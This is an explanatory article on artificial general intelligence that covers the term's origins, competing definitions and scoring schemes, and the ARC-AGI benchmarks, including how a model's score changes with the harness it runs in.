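# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, why some expect it soon, and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution

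## The term, its history and the questions it raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or approximates the full range of human cognitive abilities, whereas most past AI programs could do only one kind of task. Definitions differ on which abilities count, which people serve as the comparison and how well a system must perform, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI arrives safely. Some researchers expect AGI within a few years, and some think its effect on society could equal or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

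### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future weapons by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared an arms race between states whose factories and armies could run without people. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in nearly any part of an industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He thought such systems might appear in the first few decades of the twenty-first century, and that wage labour would then "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world economy. He also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. Factories could copy a trained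 system without educating each copy for 20 years, the copies would not tire, and electronic circuits already carried signals a million times faster than neurons.

Computer scientists came to the phrase separately. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but that term implied that other systems were "weak AI", which seemed an insult to the builders of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already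 used "strong AI" to name the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Pennachin and Goertzel opened the book, published in 2007, with the chapter *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They contrasted AGI with what they called "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. They granted that some of these programs did their jobs extremely well, but were less convinced than most of their colleagues that solving small problems one at a time would eventually add up to a whole mind. They reasoned that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

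They also presented AGI as the original aim of AI research, which the field had largely given up because it proved so hard. Their history of failed attempts partly supports this account. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals, could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them. Cyc, a project begun in the mid-1980s to write down all of common sense in formal logic, ended up as a useful database. By the 1990s the ambition had become an embarrassment. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

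Companies then adopted the term and changed its meaning. Pennachin and Goertzel had meant a system that solves varied problems in varied domains, learns from its surroundings and gets better at new kinds of problem with experience. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work instead of breadth of mind, and it requires better-than-human results. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind stays closer to the older sense, thinking of AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

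Some companies have recently started using AGI-related terms with investors. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal (2026) reports that 29 companies used such language about their own business in filings with the US securities regulator between January 2023 and mid-October 2026. Of these, 21 started after June 2025. The count includes "superintelligence" and its variants, and companies may not distinguish between these terms and AGI.

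### Generality, performance, superintelligence and consciousness

A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt nearly any subject. Generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does each) are therefore separate scales, and a system can be high on one and low on the other.

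*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) arranges the two scales in a grid. Its examples of narrow systems with superhuman performance include the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Among general systems, it places the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level for AI, "emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. It also notes that such systems perform unevenly. The chatbots of that year could write a short essay about as well as a typical skilled adult but were much weaker at mathematics. This unevenness, usually called a jagged profile, makes it harder to judge whether a system has reached "human level". In remarks quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expects AGI itself to be jagged, but with even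 its weakest skills good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

Human intelligence is not fully general either. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, presumably because the mind evolved for social life. So "general" in AGI means general in roughly the way people are.

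Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies further along the performance scale and would far exceed the best humans, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive work. The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. The early AGI researchers expected their work to lead to superintelligence because they saw nothing special about the human level.

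In ordinary use, people confuse AGI with artificial superintelligence (ASI). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk of AGI mean what he would call ASI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on future war from the website of Marine Corps University, uses the terms as synonyms ("Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence"). This confusion changes what evidence people ask for. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean superintelligence will reject a claim of AGI for reasons that don't apply to a system of ordinary human ability.

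Breadth also matters for claims of superintelligence. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, together with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. Musk was arguing from exceptional performance in one area, and even a correct proof would not answer LeCun's objection that AI lacks generality.

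Most definitions now in use concern only what a system can do and do not require it to be conscious. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious", because he cared only about the jobs they could take over. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine has it, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. Pennachin and Goertzel were less strict about leaving it out in the 2007 book, where they wrote of software with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings".

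### Models, agents and tests

The present debate centres on language models, which are programs that take in a passage of text and calculate which word is likely to come next. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction is special among seemingly narrow tasks, because predicting well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. People who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, so his argument has to rest on how the models behave rather than on how human brains work.

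Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It requires chips, electricity and money, and forecasters often use it because outsiders can estimate it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticized today's models, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of compute to answer the simplest query.

An agent is a model that its developers have given a goal and tools to act with, such as a web browser or a program for editing files. It takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one, sometimes hundreds of times in a row. When asked about a software fault, an agent opens the files, changes them and runs the tests, instead of only explaining the repair as a chatbot would.

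Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The model works on the tasks through a harness, the software that controls what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it may use. Changing the harness can affect the score as much as switching to a new model. For example, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

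One critic, a panellist at the World Science Festival, went further and argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years has come from the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. The panellist also argued that the industry underplays this because it profits from the story that more data and compute are enough. The Astra scores show that a harness can have a large effect on one test, but not how much of the overall progress is due to harnesses.

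Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are examples. Electricity lit houses, drove factory machines and made the refrigerator and the radio possible. Economists who try to predict the effects of AI often start with such cases because there are records of how fast these technologies spread and how much they raised output. People dispute whether AGI would be just another general-purpose technology, since no earlier technology could do most of the work of the people who used it.

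### Three questions and one definition

Debates about AGI mix three questions: whether it has arrived, when it will, and how large its effects would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions mattered little while AGI was far away but become relevant as it gets closer.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that generality is the key property of AGI and that the language models of the time already had it. If they are right, AGI had arrived by 2023 and doesn't need to be forecast. Its effects can also be observed, because they include whatever language models have done to work and the economy since then. AGI in this sense can exist without the world looking much different.

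Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI arrives when machines outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match this standard to their "exceptional" level, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and place the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted as AGI three levels lower. If no system has met the charter's standard, the date of arrival is again a forecast. The expected effect is also larger, almost by definition, because a machine that does most paid work better than people could in principle replace them in it. Bostrom guessed that with cheap, fast AI workers, output "could" double every year, but those workers did not exist when he made the guess, and it does not apply to the chatbots of 2023.

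It can be defensible to predict that AGI will arrive soon under a lenient definition, or that it will have enormous effects under a demanding one, but neither definition supports combining the two predictions. Other approaches include the effect in the definition, as with "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Whether AGI had arrived became a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", though the AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Others in the field disagree, including Goertzel, who told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster.

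## Definitions that compare a system's abilities with a person's

To find out whether a machine matches a person, researchers must choose which abilities to test, whom to compare the machine with and how to combine the results. Two groups at Google DeepMind and a group around Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, have each published a method. Hendrycks's group gives a system a percentage, while the DeepMind groups give it a profile or a level.

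### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who score well at remembering stories also tend to score well at remembering lists, for example, the method treats both tests as signs of a shared ability.

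The procedure covers ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower ones with their own points. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning consists of 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one adaptation test, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

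The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't contain a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this because automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they are meant to measure, and because companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a test. They advise graders to reword questions in case a model has been trained on similar ones. They accept the drawback that two graders can reach different totals.

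They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
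| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
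| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57%. Its profile is jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A typical storage question is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" In retrieval, GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency but none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up facts that a model presents as true. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

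Developers can work around some of these weaknesses by giving a model the whole history of a project to read, or by connecting it to a search engine so that it relies less on what it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are. Rereading such long texts at each step takes a lot of compute, and they expect this approach to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

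The 57% is the total for GPT-5, a system from 2025, and doesn't show whether later systems such as GPT-6 Astra meet the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, so no 2026 model had an official score.

### What the average hides

A person with GPT-5's profile would have severe amnesia, though its total of 57% suggests a system a little more than halfway to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it had nothing in long-term storage, and they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

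Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is the wrong formula, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The paper replaces it with the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, each out of 100, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. The formula divides by zero when p is 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. For a system with two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 40.

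GPT-5's ten scores out of 100 are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The zero is for long-term memory storage. It makes the product of the scores zero, and therefore the geometric mean too, however high the other nine scores are. Fourati's table gives 16% instead because the calculation avoids a zero result by replacing the zero score with one-millionth. The 16% has little meaning of its own, since a replacement a hundred times smaller would give about 10%.

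Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from an earlier total of 58% to about 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 24% is less sensitive to the replacement number, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

Nearly all of the drop comes from the single zero score, which brings M(p) close to zero over half of the range. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 out of 100 on storage. The ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to roughly 55%. The steep penalty is reasonable if a mind without lasting memory can't be general, but readers can already see the gap in the ten scores. Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence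 because percentages on two different tests don't share a scale.

The equal weights are open to a similar objection, since it isn't obvious that speed should count as much as reasoning. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 5% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 49%. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and grant that other weightings could be reasonable.

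Neither dispute affects the definition, because a system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100% under any weighting and any value of p. The formula changes how close to AGI a system with lower marks appears, so it matters more for tracking progress than for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, avoids the averaging problem by not calculating a total. It criticises earlier attempts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering only part of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with human performance.

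Their framework has its own list of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

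Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that the system cannot have been trained on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. They report each percentage separately, so a system might score 95% for reasoning and 10% for learning.

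According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. They consider a system above the median on all ten faculties to match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten to match almost anyone in it, but they don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI.

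They also publish no results for real systems. Their charts show three hypothetical systems, because many of the faculties on their list lack good tests. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning is one of the five even though the ability to learn new skills is central to several definitions of AGI.

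Tools also complicate the comparison. For example, a question about a historical event is meant to test memory, but a system with web access can look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

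### Levels, and minimal and full AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a grid that rates AI systems by performance and generality, with the higher performance levels defined by percentiles. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at one of these levels as a general system, an AI must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 one level below "competent", which they think is the level that best fits most existing definitions of AGI.

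Morris and colleagues count a system's abilities even if nobody has deployed it, because legal or ethical concerns can keep a capable system out of use. They also want tests built on real-world tasks that people value, even if those tasks are hard to score automatically.

However, they did not build such a test. They leave open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also fail at some tasks. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Testers would have to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list them all in advance.

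Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, later described a simpler scale in an interview. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he calls an agent "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that.

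To test for AGI, Legg would first give a system a broad set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to it would spend months looking for something it couldn't do. This search suits a jagged system, whose failures may be in areas that standard tests don't cover. But whether the teams find a weak point also depends on how skilled and persistent they are.

### Do human tests suit machines?

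Psychologists can use a few tasks on an intelligence test to assess a broad ability, such as memory, because people who do well on those tasks usually do well on related ones. It is less clear that this works for machines. GPT-5 got perfect marks for mathematics and reading but couldn't retain a name from one day to the next, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

There is some evidence that machine abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the compute used in training. This suggests that larger models tend to be better at most of what researchers test, but it doesn't show that their abilities divide into the same ten groups as human ones. Researchers would need to run the factor analysis on results from many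 AI systems to check that, and scores for two models are far too few.

Morris and colleagues had already warned that tests from psychology may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person, and that researchers should check this before using them. Burnell and colleagues think that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities missing from a list of human ones. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test has to start with them. Their test also measures many narrow abilities directly, which makes it harder for a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

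Their answer works better for the definition than for the measurement. A list of things an educated adult can do is a usable checklist even if the items are unrelated in a machine. But every practical test samples only a few tasks from each ability, and without clustering, a good result on those tasks is much weaker evidence of how the system would do on the rest.

Newer systems' abilities have remained uneven. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd responded to claims that GPT-5.3 and the programming agent Claude Code were AGI. He concluded that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and still worse than almost all people at others. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). These problems largely match the areas where GPT-5 lost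 points, although whether language models can learn continually is disputed. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the AI researcher Toby Walsh confidently predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he had no test results to offer.

### Which person is the standard?

Each of the three procedures compares machines with a different group of people. Morris and colleagues choose the comparison group to suit the task. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This standard is higher than "50th percentile" suggests, because no single person is skilled at most cognitive tasks. A system that matched the typical skilled adult at most of them would have a wider range of skills than any person.

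Burnell and colleagues use the same sample for every task, which is more lenient. Even so, most people would not be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be (½ to the tenth power). The true share is higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but it must be below half because half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty.

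The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to such standards, arguing that a definition the average person fails must be wrong because people are the standard examples of general intelligence. It proposes the name "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack things like long-term memory. The average person would probably score below 100% by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who explain that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area in the test, and that a college degree would not be enough.

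Hassabis sets a much higher standard. He requires an AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and in January 2026 he said that this includes the abilities of the greatest scientists and artists. It should be able to come up with a theory like general relativity or create a new genre of art, as Picasso did. His reason is that human brains have done these things. The argument makes sense if AGI has to match the best that human brains can do, but no individual has ever met this standard in every field. Hassabis's AGI is therefore closer to the "full" AGI than to the "minimal" AGI described by Legg, who co-founded the same laboratory.

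The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes these remarks with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and writes that he shares the definition, though he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the lower standard of a well-educated adult. Legg once described AGI on social media as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier.

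### Bodies and economic value

Hassabis would also require physical intelligence, like that of athletes, and thinks robots are still far from it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues say physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI, but they accept that a machine might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot under generation but leave touch and smell for later versions.

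Hendrycks and colleagues also leave economic value out of their ten abilities. They point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent, so income is a poor sign of general ability. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their score covers the abilities of an educated adult, not the specialised know-how of an occupation, and they say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

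## Learning new skills as the test, and whether language models can pass it

A system may be able to do every task on a list because its developers trained it on each one, so some researchers want to test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. They see skills as a product of intelligence, but one that a machine can also get from its programmers or from huge amounts of practice.

### Universal intelligence

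Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave this view a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything seen so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs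 a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so to do well across all of them it has to work out the rules as it goes. A chess program would earn reward in chess but almost none in the other environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to check whether each shorter program also simulates μ. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, wrote that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Their prototype draws short programs at random, runs an agent in the environment each one produces, and averages the rewards.

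The weights are also open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, so a different language can change the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. If the situations that matter to people aren't especially simple, an agent could earn a high Υ by doing well in environments that don't matter to them.

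### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet narrowed the question to the kinds of task people can learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

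Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts a task. Experience is the useful information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system couldn't have got from the practice examples alone, so a test that repeats the practice material has a generalisation difficulty of zero.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game until each wins 60% of its games. Both face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 99. The quicker learner scores 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.06 and the slower one scores 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.003. They play equally well, but by this measure the quicker learner is 20 times as intelligent. A programmer couldn't raise the slower system's score by writing the winning strategy into it, because that would increase the relevant knowledge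 it starts with.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines these quantities using shortest programs, so his full formula is no easier to calculate than theirs. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. As a practical test, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant.

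### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells by 30 and in up to 10 colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that children acquire early, such as objects and basic geometry, and every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds for one from the second.

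Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers trained larger ones. The latest models still did poorly on it in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the breakthrough in late 2024 by working through a problem at length before answering. By November 2026, the top scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

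The foundation believes these scores come only partly from reasoning, because developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that the models no longer have much to work out. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC-AGI's colour code in its reasoning, even though the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour.

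ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. With no instructions, the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, over a series of levels that build on one another. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

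The score depends on how few actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. If a model finishes the first three levels with scores of 100%, 25% and 100% and then gets stuck, its total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15, or 30%. An overall score of 100% means a system finished everything about as efficiently as the human comparison group.

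That group is stronger than the average person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. That is why it says people can solve 100% of the games. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

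### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Common | 0.50% |
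| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Common | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Common | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Common | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The common harness, which ARC Prize calls "Standard", keeps the notes a model writes but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that this badly hampered GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

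The foundation later tested Astra with the same two features, in a harness it calls "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at least 96.7% with these features at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning, and between 17.5% and 62.7% on the common harness. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored far higher when it kept its earlier work than it did at any setting on the common harness, where it lost most of its earlier reasoning.

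Much of the 37-point gap therefore comes from memory within a game rather than from Astra's ability to discover rules. Whether that memory should count is debatable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the benchmark's release, listed memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would demand, and the foundation still believes a future AGI should succeed on the common harness by deciding for itself what to write down. On the other hand, people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use and ruled out only harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it.

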